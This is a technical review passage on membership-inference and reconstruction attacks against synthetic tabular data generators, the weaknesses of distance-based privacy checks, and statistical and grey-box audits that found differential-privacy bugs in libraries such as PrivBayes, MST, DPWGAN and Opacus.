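The choice of features largely determines what an attack can find. In *Synthetic Data – Anonymisation Groundhog Day*, Stadler, Oprisanu and Troncoso (2022) tried three sets of features: simple summaries of each column, such as its average and maximum; a histogram of each column; and the correlations between pairs of columns. All three describe the table as a whole, so even an unusual record, such as that of a 93-year-old woman with a rare blood disease, may hardly change them.

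*TAPAS* (Houssiau, Cohen and colleagues, 2022), a toolbox of attacks, chooses features to fit the target. It picks random subsets of columns and, for each subset, counts the synthetic rows that match the target on every column. If the target is a woman in her nineties with a particular blood disease, including her record in the training data might raise the count of synthetic patients in their nineties with that disease from zero to two, although the average age stays the same.

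Houssiau and colleagues compared an attack using targeted counts with the attack of Stadler and colleagues on MST at ε = 10, using tables of 500 census records. The attacker knew every record except one, and knew that the missing one was either the target or a particular other person. The attack using targeted counts had an AUC of 0.70, and the other had 0.63. A guarantee of ε = 10 allows an almost perfect attack, so even the better result is far below the limit. They could not tell whether the attack was too weak, the records were too ordinary, or MST is more private than its proof shows.

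DOMIAS, from van Breugel, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Membership Inference Attacks against Synthetic Data through Overfitting Detection*, needs no shadow models. It estimates how densely the synthetic rows and the reference records each cluster around the target x, and divides one by the other:

score(x) = p_syn(x) / p_ref(x)

If records like the target's make up 0.03% of the synthetic rows but only 0.01% of the reference data, the ratio is 3, which suggests that the generator has overfitted to her record. Records of a more common type of patient, making up 2% of both tables, have a ratio of 1, which doesn't suggest overfitting.

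Several earlier attacks used only the synthetic density, so they would have flagged the common patient and missed the rare one. Their results also depended on an arbitrary choice of scale, because replacing incomes with their logarithms can turn a peak in the density into a trough. The ratio avoids this problem because the change of scale multiplies both densities by the same factor, which cancels.

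Van Breugel and colleagues found that DOMIAS worked better when the generator had fewer training records, trained for longer or released more rows. With large training sets, the AUC of every attack they tried fell to almost 0.5. But in records of about 40,000 heart-failure patients, a minority taking one type of blood-pressure drug was much easier to attack than the rest. Most of the older attacks did not reveal this difference and understated the minority's risk.

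Ganev and De Cristofaro (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Similarity-based Privacy Metrics*, ran all three kinds of attack on one outlier in a reduced version of the Adult census data. They trained every generator without DP, including the ones designed to use it. The table gives the AUC of each attack.

| Generator, without DP | Stadler and colleagues | Targeted counts | DOMIAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| PrivBayes | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.55 |
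| MST | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| DPGAN | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.66 |
| PATE-GAN | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| CTGAN | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.56 |

They tested the attacks on 800 models each for PrivBayes and MST and on 200 for each GAN. Chance alone moves an AUC by about 0.02 with 800 models and 0.04 with 200, so the small differences mean little. The larger differences show how much the measured risk can depend on the attack. An auditor who used only DOMIAS would have considered CTGAN fairly safe for this person, but the targeted counts exposed them. However, DOMIAS takes much less computation, because one pair of density estimates can score everyone in the table.

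Later attacks use more knowledge of the generator. *MAMA-MIA*, which *TAMIS* (2025) describes as inspired by DOMIAS, requires the attacker to know the method and all its settings.

### The Groundhog Day study

Stadler and colleagues tested whether synthetic data protect people better than sanitisation, the older practice of editing real rows before release. They used the Adult data and hospital records from Texas, and began with three generators that have no DP. IndHist draws each column independently from its histogram, BayNet is PrivBayes without the noise, and CTGAN is the tabular GAN that DP-CTGAN is based on.

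Each generator trained on 1,000 records and produced 1,000 rows. The attacker had 10,000 reference records and trained 10 shadow models. The researchers attacked 10 people in each dataset, five chosen at random and five outliers chosen by hand for a rare category or an extreme value, such as a very large hospital bill.

The attack did little better than guessing on the random targets, but it exposed many of the outliers. With the summary features, it was right more than 60% of the time on average for four of the five Texas outliers, and more than 99% of the time for one of them when the generator was CTGAN.

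Which person was most exposed depended on the generator and the features the attack used. Against IndHist on the Adult data, the attack was right 68% of the time about the most exposed person when it used summaries. When it used correlations, a different person was most exposed, and the attack was right about them more than 84% of the time. IndHist ignores correlations between columns, so its owner would have had no reason to expect an attack using them to do better.

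The researchers then attacked PrivBayes and PATE-GAN at ε = 0.1, where the guarantee limits an attacker's accuracy to about 55%. With the public code, the attack was more than 95% accurate on two of the five Texas outliers. Both programs were reading column ranges and categories from the real records, which is called metadata leakage. After the researchers changed the code to take this information as a separate input, most outliers had the promised protection, but a few results still exceeded the limit, and they could not fully explain why.

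The comparison with sanitisation used a procedure that NHS England had described. It groups categories, blurs dates and places, deletes rows with rare values, caps large numbers and makes each person share their demographic details with others. Some Texas outliers were well protected because the procedure was likely to delete their rows. For three others, at least one attack on the sanitised data was right at least 85% of the time. BayNet reduced this to at most 76%, and PrivBayes reduced it further. However, one patient whom sanitisation had protected completely was easier to attack in the synthetic data.

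The extra protection reduced the synthetic data's utility. The researchers trained classifiers to sort patients into five classes by their predicted risk of dying, and tested the classifiers on real records from the following year.

| Classifier trained on | 1,000 original records | 5,000 original records |
|---|---|---|
| Real data | 72.2% | 74.2% |
| BayNet | 68.0% | 68.9% |
| PrivBayes, ε = 10 | 62.0% | 68.4% |

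Sanitised data gave 70.5% with 1,000 records. Simple statistics were distorted much more. The average charge for accommodation was between $9,000 and $11,000 in the real samples, but between $218,000 and $232,000 in BayNet's synthetic data.

Stadler and colleagues also measured how much one patient's record helps a classifier with similar patients, which matters to analysts who need to find fraud or rare medical events. In real or sanitised data, adding a single outlier could change the chance of a correct prediction for a similar patient by 30 percentage points or more. With PrivBayes at ε = 1, the change was at most 6 points.

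Stadler and colleagues mainly object that nobody can predict these gains and losses. To know how well a synthetic table protects someone, the data owner would have to know which features an attacker will use and whether the generator has preserved them. Sanitisation follows fixed rules, so the owner can tell in advance which rows and details will disappear. Stadler and colleagues conclude that synthetic data offer no better trade-off between privacy and utility than sanitisation, especially for studying outliers.

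### How well the conclusions hold up

As far as is known, no one has published a direct rebuttal of the study, but several of its results depend on the generators and settings it used. All five generators date from 2019 or earlier. The study did not include MST or AIM, and it limited PrivBayes to one parent per column. In the 2025 benchmark, classifiers trained on AIM's data performed nearly as well as those trained on real data on three of five datasets, though all five had about 38,000 records or more.

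Even within the study, the results depended on the size of the table. At ε = 10, PrivBayes was 6 percentage points less accurate than BayNet with 1,000 records, but only half a point less accurate with 5,000. With 5,000 records, most of the remaining loss came from the Bayesian network and the bins, which both methods use.

The absurd accommodation charges came from the wide column ranges, which the researchers had set from other records and the program divided into 25 bins each. Noise was not the cause, since BayNet adds none. When the program read the ranges from its training data instead, BayNet's error fell from about $215,000 to $9,000, and that of PrivBayes at ε = 10 fell from $621,000 to $34,000. This was unsafe, however, because it again exposed three of the five outliers at every ε tested. A private estimate of the range, using part of the privacy budget, might have avoided much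 of the error without the leak.

The argument about unpredictability is strongest for generators without DP. With DP, the hospital knows the worst-case privacy loss for every patient before it runs the program, whatever features the attacker chooses. The effect on utility is harder to predict, but the hospital can estimate part of it if the generator is built from marginals, because it knows how much noise was added to each measured table.

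The objection about outliers also applies to newer private generators, because DP prevents them from preserving the effect of a single unusual patient. An analyst who needs that patient's record needs access to the real data, protected in some other way.

Comparisons with older methods also depend on the generator. Van Breugel and colleagues used DOMIAS to compare several generators with simply adding random noise to real records. CTGAN and PATE-GAN had a worse trade-off between privacy and data quality than the noisy records, while PrivBayes and a VAE for tables were among the best options.

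### Why passing a similarity check shows little

Attacks with shadow models take a lot of computation, so many organisations use a faster check based on distance. The most common is distance to the closest record (DCR). Before training, the organisation sets aside some real records as a holdout set. It then measures the distance from each synthetic row to its nearest training record, and does the same for each holdout record. In the usual test, the release passes if the 5th percentile of the synthetic distances is at least as large as that of the holdout distances.

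Two related checks often accompany it. One counts exact copies of training records, and the other divides the distance to the nearest record by the distance to the second nearest. All three are meant to detect memorisation, though *A Consensus Privacy Metrics Framework for Synthetic Data* (2025) notes that their users rarely explain why similarity should measure privacy.

Ganev and De Cristofaro examined the public claims of twelve companies that sell synthetic data software. All twelve used a similarity-based check or filter, and five did not offer DP. Nearly all said their products comply with privacy laws. The checks are commercially attractive because they need no shadow models, give the customer a score to show a regulator, and place no limit on how much data the customer can generate. DP, by contrast, takes specialist knowledge to implement.

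A release can pass all three checks and still badly violate people's privacy. Ganev and De Cristofaro point out that a company could publish the holdout set itself. Its distances to the training data would match the benchmark exactly, because the benchmark is computed from that same set, but every record would belong to a real person. In another example, they combined slightly altered copies of every outlier with a huge number of identical harmless rows. The harmless rows made up so much of the table that the 5th percentile of distances looked safe.

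In *The DCR Delusion*, Yao, Krčo and colleagues (2025) showed that the checks also miss privacy leaks in data from ordinary generators. They trained IndHist, BayNet and CTGAN on three datasets and attacked 100 outliers in each of the nine combinations, using targeted counts and 1,000 shadow models. In seven combinations, every synthetic dataset passed all three checks, yet the attack still had an AUC above 0.8 for some records. Only BayNet on British census data had a substantial share of datasets fail (12%), and the attack worked equally well on those that passed.

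The clearest case is the one person in the Adult data whose native country is Holand-Netherlands. That category appeared in 92% of CTGAN's synthetic datasets when it trained on the person's record, and in none when it trained without it. An attacker who finds the category in the synthetic data can therefore tell that this person was in the training data. DCR does not detect this because it gives every column similar weight. The synthetic rows with the rare country differed from the person's real record in other columns, so they were not the closest rows to it.

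People who were not outliers were also at risk. Yao and colleagues repeated the attack against BayNet on all 1,000 Adult training records, and the AUC was at least 0.8 for 54 of them and at least 0.6 for 200. This helps explain why Stadler and colleagues found random targets safe. If 5.4% of people are highly exposed, five random targets will include none of them about three times in four. Stadler and colleagues also used far fewer shadow models in their attack.

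Newer generators without DP are no safer. Yao and colleagues trained ten models with each of two diffusion methods for tables, TabDDPM and ClavaDDPM. All 20 synthetic datasets passed the DCR test, but on most of them a black-box attack identified more than 5% of members without wrongly flagging any of 200 non-members. With so few non-members, the actual false positive rate could still be as high as about 1.5%. A white-box attack identified more than 20% of members on all ten TabDDPM datasets and on more than half of the ClavaDDPM datasets.

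Some researchers rank generators by the average distance to the closest record (DCR), treating larger distances as better privacy. Yao and colleagues found no useful relationship between average DCR and the success of attacks. For the black-box attack on TabDDPM, the two had a positive correlation of 0.47, meaning that more distant data tended to leak more, although ten datasets are too few to establish a trend.

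DCR can also raise false alarms. *Systematic Assessment of Tabular Data Synthesis* (2024) explains that when real records lie close together, good synthetic rows will also be close to them, even if no single person's record has influenced those rows.

### Inferring one column and rebuilding whole records

In attribute inference, the attacker knows most of a person's record and wants the missing value, such as a diagnosis. One method fills in each possible diagnosis and checks which completed record is closest to a synthetic row. Another trains a classifier on the synthetic data to predict the diagnosis from the other columns.

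The second method can succeed even if the person was never in the data, because smoking predicts disease. To separate this from a leak about individuals, TAPAS gives the targets random values in the sensitive column, which no general pattern can predict. Stadler and colleagues instead subtract the attack's success when the target is absent from its success when the target is present. By that measure, synthetic data protected the length of a patient's hospital stay almost completely. It protected race little better than the real records did, mainly because even those gave the attacker little advantage.

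In a reconstruction attack, the attacker tries to recover whole records without knowing any of them first. An attack by Ganev and De Cristofaro recovered between 78% and 100% of the outliers in the training data, across five generators and several datasets. It needs more than a released table, because the attacker must be able to generate new data and submit altered versions to the similarity checks, which some vendors allow. The attacker can then change one column at a time and use the reported distance to get closer to a real record.

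Training the generator with DP does not stop this attack. The checks compare each submission with the real records and report the result without noise, so the post-processing rule no longer applies. A vendor that adds such a check to a private generator as an extra safeguard can therefore invalidate the DP guarantee. Ganev and De Cristofaro show that a simpler version of the attack can use two queries to determine whether a target's record is among the real records. The attacker counts exact matches before and after adding that record to the synthetic data.

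### How seldom researchers attack private generators

Ghosheh and colleagues reviewed GANs for health records in 2022 and found that papers with a DP guarantee generally did not test further for leaks, because they considered the guarantee sufficient. One exception applied DP to some columns and tested the finished model with attacks. Papers without DP did test membership inference, but often by checking whether a synthetic row lay within a chosen distance of the target. This test has much the same weaknesses as DCR.

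Other researchers noticed the gap in the same year. Jordon, Houssiau and colleagues called attacks on synthetic data underexplored in their Turing Institute report, and the TAPAS paper said the same of reconstruction. Van Breugel and colleagues recall a 2020 competition in which no attacker beat random guessing on half or more of the datasets. Such results could easily have been mistaken for evidence of privacy when the attacks were merely weak.

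Attacks have since become stronger and more common, but researchers still rely on distance measures to support privacy claims. Yao and colleagues report that a growing number of papers published at leading machine learning conferences support their privacy claims for diffusion models and other new generators with distance to closest record (DCR) alone.

Many of the attack studies also leave out the private generators that most need testing. Yao and colleagues attacked only generators without DP, and Ganev and De Cristofaro switched DP off in their main experiments. TAPAS, however, included PrivBayes and MST at ε = 10, and *High Epsilon Synthetic Data Vulnerabilities in MST and PrivBayes* (2024) describes attacks on the same two methods at ε values from 1 to 1,000. Those attacks began as an entry in the SNAKE contest. At ε = 100 or 1,000, though, the guarantee is almost meaningless, so a successful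 attack there reveals little about a sensible setting.

Synthetic text has had even less scrutiny. In *Phantoms and Disclosures*, Amin, Das and colleagues (2026) knew of only one earlier audit of synthetic text that used the released data instead of the model. That audit required planting made-up records (canaries) in the training data and training extra models for comparison. Their own audit needs only the synthetic text and a holdout set.

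The auditor assigns each real record to the training half or the holdout half by a coin toss, and generates text from the training half. A program searches the generated text for details that belong to only one person, such as a phone number. Matches with the holdout half cannot come from the training data, so Amin and colleagues call them phantom disclosures. They arise because a generator has learned what phone numbers look like, or because the same records were in a language model's pretraining data. If the generator has learned nothing about individuals, the two halves should have about the same number of matches.

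| Dataset and method | Personal details matched | Training half | Holdout half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance, fine-tuned without DP | 763 | 492 | 271 |
| Postings, rewritten by a language model | 121 | 116 | 5 |
| Finance, fine-tuned with DP-SGD at ε = 10 | 26 | 15 | 11 |

In the first row, 36% of the apparent leaks were not real leaks, so a simple count would have overstated the problem. The second row is more worrying because the researchers had told the model to leave out personal information. Rewriting also left traces that a search for exact matches would miss. Amin and colleagues could identify members with an AUC of 0.93 by comparing the meaning of whole comments from New York Times readers.

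Their own tests detected no leak from text produced with DP-SGD. A split of 15 to 11 could easily occur by chance, but with so few matches the tests could also miss a small leak. The older method with planted records did detect a slight leak on another dataset at the same ε, with an AUC of 0.56, well within what the guarantee allows.

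## Audits that test the claimed privacy level of working code

A hospital that releases synthetic data from MST at ε = 1 trusts that the code correctly implements what was proved. An audit tests this by attacking the code under conditions that favour the attacker and comparing the measured leak with the claimed ε. Audits have found errors in several widely used generators, including one that expert reviewers had approved.

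### The distinguishing game

An audit repeats a simple game thousands of times.

1. The auditor chooses a table and one extra record, the target.
2. A script tosses a coin to decide whether to add the target to the table, then runs the generator.
3. The auditor sees the output and guesses whether the target was in the table.

The auditor knows every other record and can pick the most exposed target possible. DP has to hold even against an attacker with these advantages, though few real attackers have them. For PrivBayes, whose proof uses the replace-one definition, the script replaces the target with another record instead of leaving it out.

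The false positive rate α is the share of runs without the target in which the auditor guesses that the target was present. The false negative rate β is the share of runs with the target in which the auditor misses it. Under (ε, δ)-DP, the true positive rate 1 − β is at most e^ε · α + δ. If δ = 0, an auditor who detects the target in 60% of the runs that include it and raises a false alarm in 10% of the runs that don't shows that e^ε is at least 6, so ε is at least ln 6, or about 1.8.

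Luck could explain such rates, so the auditor replaces them with their 95% upper confidence limits, ᾱ and β̄. The empirical epsilon is

ε_emp = max{ ln((1 − ᾱ − δ)/β̄), ln((1 − β̄ − δ)/ᾱ), 0 }

A result of 0 means that the audit detected no leak.

The confidence limits also cap the epsilon an audit can report. If the auditor plays 400 games with the target and 400 without it and never makes a mistake, each true error rate could still be as high as about 0.009. The audit can then report at most ln(0.991/0.009), or about 4.7, even if the program publishes its input. With 1,000 games on each side, the cap is only 5.6. An empirical epsilon of 10 would take about 81,000 games on each side without a mistake, and Annamalai and colleagues say that auditing at that level takes millions of observations in practice.

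For programs that use Gaussian noise, auditors can avoid most of this problem by estimating μ instead:

μ_emp = Φ⁻¹(1 − ᾱ) − Φ⁻¹(β̄)

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the point below which a draw from a standard bell curve falls with probability p. The same 400 flawless games on each side now give a μ that converts to an ε of about 31 at a δ of 0.00001. About 22 observations are enough to audit an ε of 10. The shortcut is valid only if the program's guarantee has the Gaussian form, which rules out PrivBayes with its Laplace noise.

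### Six implementations and three kinds of attacker

In a 2024 study, Annamalai and colleagues audited an older and a newer implementation each of PrivBayes, MST and DPWGAN. The older versions of MST and DPWGAN were the original entries in the NIST contest, and the older version of PrivBayes came from DataSynthesizer, a popular open-source library. The newer versions came from Hazy, a synthetic data company where Ganev then worked; SmartNoise, a toolkit by Microsoft and the OpenDP project; and Synthcity.

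Each experiment used 10,000 trained models. Attacks that needed shadow models used 6,000 of them for training, 2,000 to set the threshold for guessing "in", and 2,000 for testing. On a 32-core server, fitting the models took 35 minutes for Hazy's PrivBayes and more than 14 hours for the NIST version of MST.

The researchers compared three levels of access by testing black-box, white-box and active white-box attackers. The active white-box attacker can also interfere with training. Hardly anyone outside the hospital could do that, but the proof for DP-SGD covers an attacker who sees every noisy gradient and chooses the target's gradient. If such an attacker learns more than ε allows, the code does not match the proof.

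The first audits were black-box attacks on generators trained on about 1,000 real records, taken either from Adult or from a list of calls to the San Francisco fire department. Each attack targeted the most exposed of 100 unusual records, as measured by short trial attacks. Six implementations, two datasets and two values of ε (1 and 4) gave 24 combinations. An attack based on targeted counts, like those in TAPAS, measured a leak above the claimed ε in 16 of them, while an attack based on the distance to the closest record (DCR) did so in only 7. In the nine cases where only the targeted counts did so, their AUC was at least 0.95, while the AUC of DCR was close to 0.5.

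All the violations came from the four implementations that had not been in the NIST contest. For the two contest entries, the empirical epsilon was close to zero at both settings. Either the entries leaked very little or the attack was too weak to measure the leak.

To find out which, the researchers made the auditor's task easier. They used tables with as few as two records besides the target, so that the target had a large effect on every count. Some tables had only three columns, and in some the target appeared twice. An empty table might have been a harsher test, but the programs crashed on it. A crash that depends on the data is itself a DP violation, since it reveals something about the input.

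The researchers also fixed each model's structure in advance, including the network for PrivBayes and the marginals for MST, so these audits tested the noisy counts but not the private selection. The table gives the empirical ε for a claimed ε of 4, using the most revealing dataset for each program. Where there is a range, the paper gives slightly different figures in different places.

| Implementation | Black-box | White-box | Active white-box |
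|---|---|---|---|
| PrivBayes (DataSynthesizer) | 4.35 | 4.62 | |
| PrivBayes (Hazy) | 2.64 | 3.2–3.4 | |
| MST (NIST) | 0.00 | 2.06 | |
| MST (SmartNoise) | 0.00 | 3.1–3.2 | |
| DPWGAN (NIST) | 0.00 | well below 4 | 2.9–3.0 |

A black-box auditor would have concluded that MST leaked nothing. The white-box attack on MST adds up the differences between the noisy counts stored in the model and the exact counts the table would have if it included the target. The total tends to be smaller when the target was in the table. At lower ε values the result was further from the claimed level, perhaps because MST merges rare values into one category, which hides an unusual target.

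For DPWGAN, even a white-box attack on the fitted networks revealed little leakage. The attack used the discriminator's realism score for the target record, since a discriminator that has overfitted gives higher scores to records it has seen. To get close to the claimed ε, the auditor had to intervene in training. Whenever the target entered a batch, the auditor replaced its gradient with a canary gradient, an artificial gradient that was zero in all but one position. The auditor then added up how far the corresponding weight moved at each step. At claimed ε values of 1, 2, 4 and 10, the audited values were 0.56, 1.29, 2.88 and 8.31.

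The best test data also differed between two versions of PrivBayes. Repeating the target almost doubled the black-box result for Hazy's version, from 1.38 to 2.64, but made no difference for DataSynthesizer's. An auditor therefore cannot use the same harsh test for every program.

### The errors they found

The most common error was metadata leakage. Four of the six programs read categories or column ranges directly from the real table, so a value that only the target has can reveal that the target's record is in the table, despite the noise. Stadler and colleagues had reported this error in DataSynthesizer in 2022, and it was still there two years later.

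Synthcity's DPWGAN reused a random seed, the starting value from which a computer generates random-looking numbers. The same seed always gives the same numbers. The library fixed the seed so that researchers could reproduce their results, but its sample code did not mention this. The noise gives no protection against an attacker who knows the seed, because the attacker can run the program on both candidate tables and see which output matches the release exactly.

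An older version of DataSynthesizer, 0.1.4, added too little noise. A privacy researcher had spotted the error by reading the code, and Annamalai and colleagues tested whether an audit could find it automatically. At claimed ε values of 1 and 2, their white-box attack measured 2.03 and 3.92, so the true ε was about twice the claim. Only an accurate audit can catch an error of this size, because an attack that measured less than half of the true ε would have given a value below the claimed one. At a claimed ε of 4, the audit detected a violation but could not measure its size, because the true value of about 8 was above the highest value it could measure, and at a claimed ε of 10 it detected no violation.

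The newer DataSynthesizer also slightly exceeded its claimed level of 4, at 4.62. Annamalai and colleagues suspect that one of its preparation steps uses the real records without enough noise, but they did not find the exact cause.

The DPWGAN entry to the NIST contest had a privacy error even though its code and written proof had passed expert review. Training stops when the privacy budget runs out, but for ε below 0.7 the program calculates that budget from the exact number of records, without adding noise. Adding one patient's record can therefore change the number of training steps, which is detectable in the synthetic rows.

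The researchers found this error only when they tried unusual settings. With a batch size of 1, the black-box attack measured an ε of 35.8 at a claimed ε of 0.1, and 34.9 at a claimed 0.4. Values this high mean that the attack was almost always right. At ε values of 1 and 4, where the program uses a different accountant, the same attack found no violation. Despite their greater access, the white-box attacks did not detect a large violation even at the low ε values, because they examined the discriminator and the error mainly affects the generator.

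### Which errors have developers fixed?

Annamalai and colleagues told the developers about the violations in February 2024. By May, Hazy's PrivBayes displayed a warning when it learned metadata from the data, but the leak remained. Synthcity's developers had replied, but version 0.2.10 still had both the metadata leak and the reused seed. DataSynthesizer, SmartNoise and the NIST DPWGAN code had not changed. The doubled ε in DataSynthesizer 0.1.4 appears to be the only error that developers had corrected, since the audit of the newer version showed a much smaller excess.

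The metadata problem has lasted longer. *Tight End-to-End Accounting for Differentially Private Synthetic Data* (Ganev, Doroshenko and colleagues, October 2026) still cited Synthcity as an example of software that builds its list of categories from the data without counting this step against the privacy budget. The paper proposes a private alternative, in which the program counts how many people have each value, adds Gaussian noise to the counts, and keeps only values whose noisy count passes a threshold. All other values go into an "other" category, so a diagnosis that only one patient has will almost never appear in the list.

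### Measuring the leak of MST and AIM accurately

The 2024 audit left a gap between the claimed and measured privacy levels at ε = 1, where earlier audits of correctly working MST code had reported an empirical epsilon of zero. In April 2026, Ganev and colleagues closed most of that gap, measuring a μ of 0.43 at ε = 1 and δ = 0.01, where the program's own accounting gives a μ of 0.45.

At the μ of 0.45 in this experiment, even the best possible attack guesses correctly only about 59% of the time. The auditor has to find an attack nearly that good and then play enough games to distinguish its success rate from the 50% expected by chance.

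The researchers gave the attacker every advantage they could. One table held ten records with zeros in all three columns, and the other held the same ten plus an eleventh with ones in all three. They trained 5,000 models on each table. For each model, the attacker saw 50 synthetic rows and the model's noisy counts. The attacker learned to tell the tables apart from 4,000 of the models. The researchers used another 2,000 to set the threshold and the remaining 4,000 to calculate the result.

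The choice of threshold explains at least some of the earlier zeros. An auditor who picks the threshold with the highest estimated μ on the validation runs may select an extreme value that scored well by chance. The false positive rate then rises on new runs, and the lower bound falls to zero. Ganev and colleagues instead picked the threshold with the largest difference between the true and false positive rates, which was much more stable.

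The audit is tight, but it covers a much reduced version of MST and AIM. In the main experiment, the program measured only single-column counts and used the whole privacy budget on them. MST and AIM are then the same algorithm, because neither selects any marginals. The researchers also switched off the merging of rare values. The result therefore confirms that the program adds the right amount of Gaussian noise to its counts, but it does not test the private selection that distinguishes MST from AIM.

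The gap between 0.43 and 0.45 is also too small to interpret, because with about 2,000 test runs for each table, chance alone moves an estimate of μ by roughly 0.04. The 0.43 is a Bayesian lower bound with 90% probability, which tends to be higher than the confidence limits in the 2024 audit.

In an appendix, Ganev and colleagues let the program measure fixed pairs or triples of columns. With pairs, an attacker who saw only the synthetic rows also reached a μ of about 0.43, whereas in 2024 black-box attacks on MST had detected no leakage. In this tiny table, 50 rows leaked almost everything the guarantee allows, although some theorems suggest that samples can leak less than the model.

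The audit also showed that the program adds more noise than it needs to. At ε = 1 and δ = 0.01, the exact formula for Gaussian noise permits a μ of about 0.53. MST and AIM convert ε to ρ more conservatively and get a μ of 0.45, so they add about 18% more noise for the same stated guarantee.

The October paper by Ganev, Doroshenko and colleagues removes two of these limitations with a new version of AIM, called AIM-GDP. Ordinary AIM tracks its budget in ρ because it mixes Gaussian noise with choices by the exponential mechanism, which had no general μ. The paper proves that a choice whose privacy loss can vary over a range of width ν has

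μ = −2Φ⁻¹(1/(e^(ν/2) + 1))

For ν = 0.1, this is about 0.063. Treating the choice as Gaussian noise with the same ρ would give 0.05, so private selection uses more of the privacy budget on this scale. But AIM uses only about a tenth of its budget on selection, and the more exact accounting for the other nine tenths saves more than selection adds. AIM-GDP can therefore use less noise than AIM, and its errors on marginals were about 3% lower on average.

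A single μ covers all of AIM-GDP, so the researchers could audit the complete algorithm, including its choice of marginals. With the same two tables and 10,000 models, they measured a μ of 0.50 against a proved limit of 0.53. This is the first tight audit of a version of AIM that chooses its own marginals. However, the tables have only three columns, which gives the algorithm at most seven marginals to choose from, so the audit hardly tests how selection behaves on a hospital's data.

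### Looking inside the program

An audit that needs thousands of runs is too slow to repeat after every change to the code, and a bad result does not show which line is wrong. *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* describes grey-box auditing, a faster method that needs only two runs on a small table.

The method relies on the fact that DP algorithms may use the real records only inside steps that add noise or make a random choice. If those steps return the same results for two neighbouring tables, everything else in the program should be the same.

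1. The tool runs the program on one table and records what goes into each noisy step and what comes out.
2. It runs the program again on a neighbouring table, with the same random numbers. This time each noisy step returns the result recorded in the first run.
3. It compares the two runs. If anything outside the noisy steps differs, real data have leaked into code that should not depend on them. If the inputs to a noisy step differ by more than the declared sensitivity, the program adds too little noise.

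If a program doubles the number of patients before adding noise but still declares a sensitivity of 1, one extra patient changes the value that receives the noise by 2, and the tool reports the step where this happens. If developers don't trust the noisy steps, the tool can also run each one many times and estimate its leak separately, which takes far less computation than rerunning the whole generator.

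The researchers examined 12 open-source libraries and found 13 privacy violations. These are the ones that matter most for synthetic data:

| Software | Error |
|---|---|
| PrivBayes in Synthcity | Chooses a link between columns privately, then checks the link's exact score to decide whether to keep it |
| PrivBayes in Synthcity | Adds no noise at all if the number of parents equals the number of columns |
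| PrivBayes and AIM in dpmm | Read the columns' ranges from the real data if the user does not supply them |
| JAM in Private-PGM | Understates the sensitivity of the score it uses to choose marginals |
| MOSTLY AI's generator | Runs two private steps on a column but counts the cost of only one |
| Opacus, a library for DP-SGD | Uses the exact number of training records to scale the gradients |

Most of these bugs are in ordinary code around a sound mechanism. JAM, a relative of AIM that can also use public data, scores a marginal by subtracting one error from another. Changing one record can raise one error by 2 and lower the other by 2, so the sensitivity is 4. The original research code used the correct value. The bug seems to have entered when the method moved into the Private-PGM package, so an audit of the original code would not have found it.

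The Opacus error matters mainly for small datasets, where one record makes a larger difference to the scale. A similar problem, reported more than two years earlier, was still open. The error in dpmm is more awkward, since Ganev and colleagues used that library for their April audit and described it as having no known violations. The two findings are compatible, because the measured μ of 0.43 implies that the program received the possible values separately. If it had read them from the table of zeros, the attacker could have spotted the target almost every time.

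The tool found no violations in the versions of AIM from Synthcity, Private-PGM and OpenDP, or in the versions of MST from dpmm, Private-PGM and OpenDP. It also found none in the DP-SGD libraries JAX Privacy and TensorFlow Privacy. The researchers also inserted infinite values and "not a number" entries, which the checks that limit a record's influence often miss. Several libraries, including dpmm in its version of AIM, crashed or passed the faulty values through to their output.

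The list of errors is incomplete because the researchers stopped examining each implementation after finding one error. The method requires developers to mark the noisy steps and the values that should not change. The tool also has to control the program's random numbers, which is hard when a program runs on many machines at once. The paper does not say which errors the developers have since corrected.

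### Auditing with a single training run

Training 10,000 models or using a reduced table is impractical for a hospital that fine-tunes a large language model with DP-SGD, where one training run may take days. A one-run audit tests many targets in a single run. The auditor creates many canaries, artificial examples designed to be easy to detect, and adds a random subset of them to the training data. After training, the auditor checks how well the included canaries can be told apart from those left out.

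Agrawal, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Let's Ask Gauss*, use more of the information that such an audit collects. At each training step, their auditor measures how far the noisy gradient points in the direction of each canary, then adds up each canary's measurements over the run. Earlier methods turned each total into a yes-or-no guess and counted the correct ones, which discards how strongly the total supported the guess. Agrawal and colleagues instead work with the totals directly. They show that the totals for included and excluded canaries follow two bell curves, and calculate ε from the curves' widths and the distance between them.

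The method measured an ε of about 6.7 on a classifier for small colour photographs trained with DP-SGD at ε = 8. Two earlier one-run methods measured 4.7 and 3.3. A program with a true ε of 8 but a claimed ε of 5 would therefore have passed both earlier audits and failed the new one.

This precision depends on two assumptions, that the other records' gradients hardly ever point in a canary's direction and that each canary's gradient is as long as the clipping limit allows. The researchers checked the first by experiment and guaranteed the second by using canary gradients with a single non-zero entry. The auditor also needs to see every noisy gradient, which an outside attacker would not see.

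One-run audits have so far been of little use for synthetic tables. Annamalai and colleagues wrote in 2024 that it was unclear how to apply the existing ones to generative models, and MST and AIM have no gradients into which a canary could be inserted. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Efficient, End-to-End, and Tight DP Auditing* (2025) describes an ideal audit, which would run the program only once or twice, leave it unmodified, use only its output, and never underestimate the leak. The audits of MST and AIM come close to the last goal but need thousands of runs. The audit by Agrawal and colleagues needs only one run, but artificial gradients have to be inserted into it.

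### Why passing an audit does not prove privacy

An audit tests particular tables, settings and attacks, but DP has to hold for all of them, so an audit can miss leaks. The NIST version of DPWGAN passed every test until someone tried a batch size of 1 at a low ε. Black-box audits of MST reported zero leakage in 2024, but two years later a better black-box attack measured almost the full leak that MST's guarantee allows.

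An audit also does not measure the risk to actual patients. In a table with ten identical people and one exception, the exception is far more exposed than almost anyone in a hospital's records would be. Such a table is the right test for an error in the code, but the resulting μ does not estimate how often an attacker would succeed against the hospital's release. Black-box attacks on real tables come closer to measuring that success rate.

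Audits can also produce false alarms. A 95% confidence limit is wrong up to one time in twenty, so anyone who audits many programs should expect a few to exceed their claimed ε by chance. Annamalai and colleagues measured an ε of 2.01 for Hazy's PrivBayes at a claimed ε of 2, but they did not count this as a violation because the result varied by about 0.35 between repetitions.

Ponomareva and colleagues still want an audit in place before anyone uses or shares DP synthetic data. A hospital could run a grey-box check whenever its software changes and a slower statistical audit before each release. Together, they would catch most of the errors described so far.

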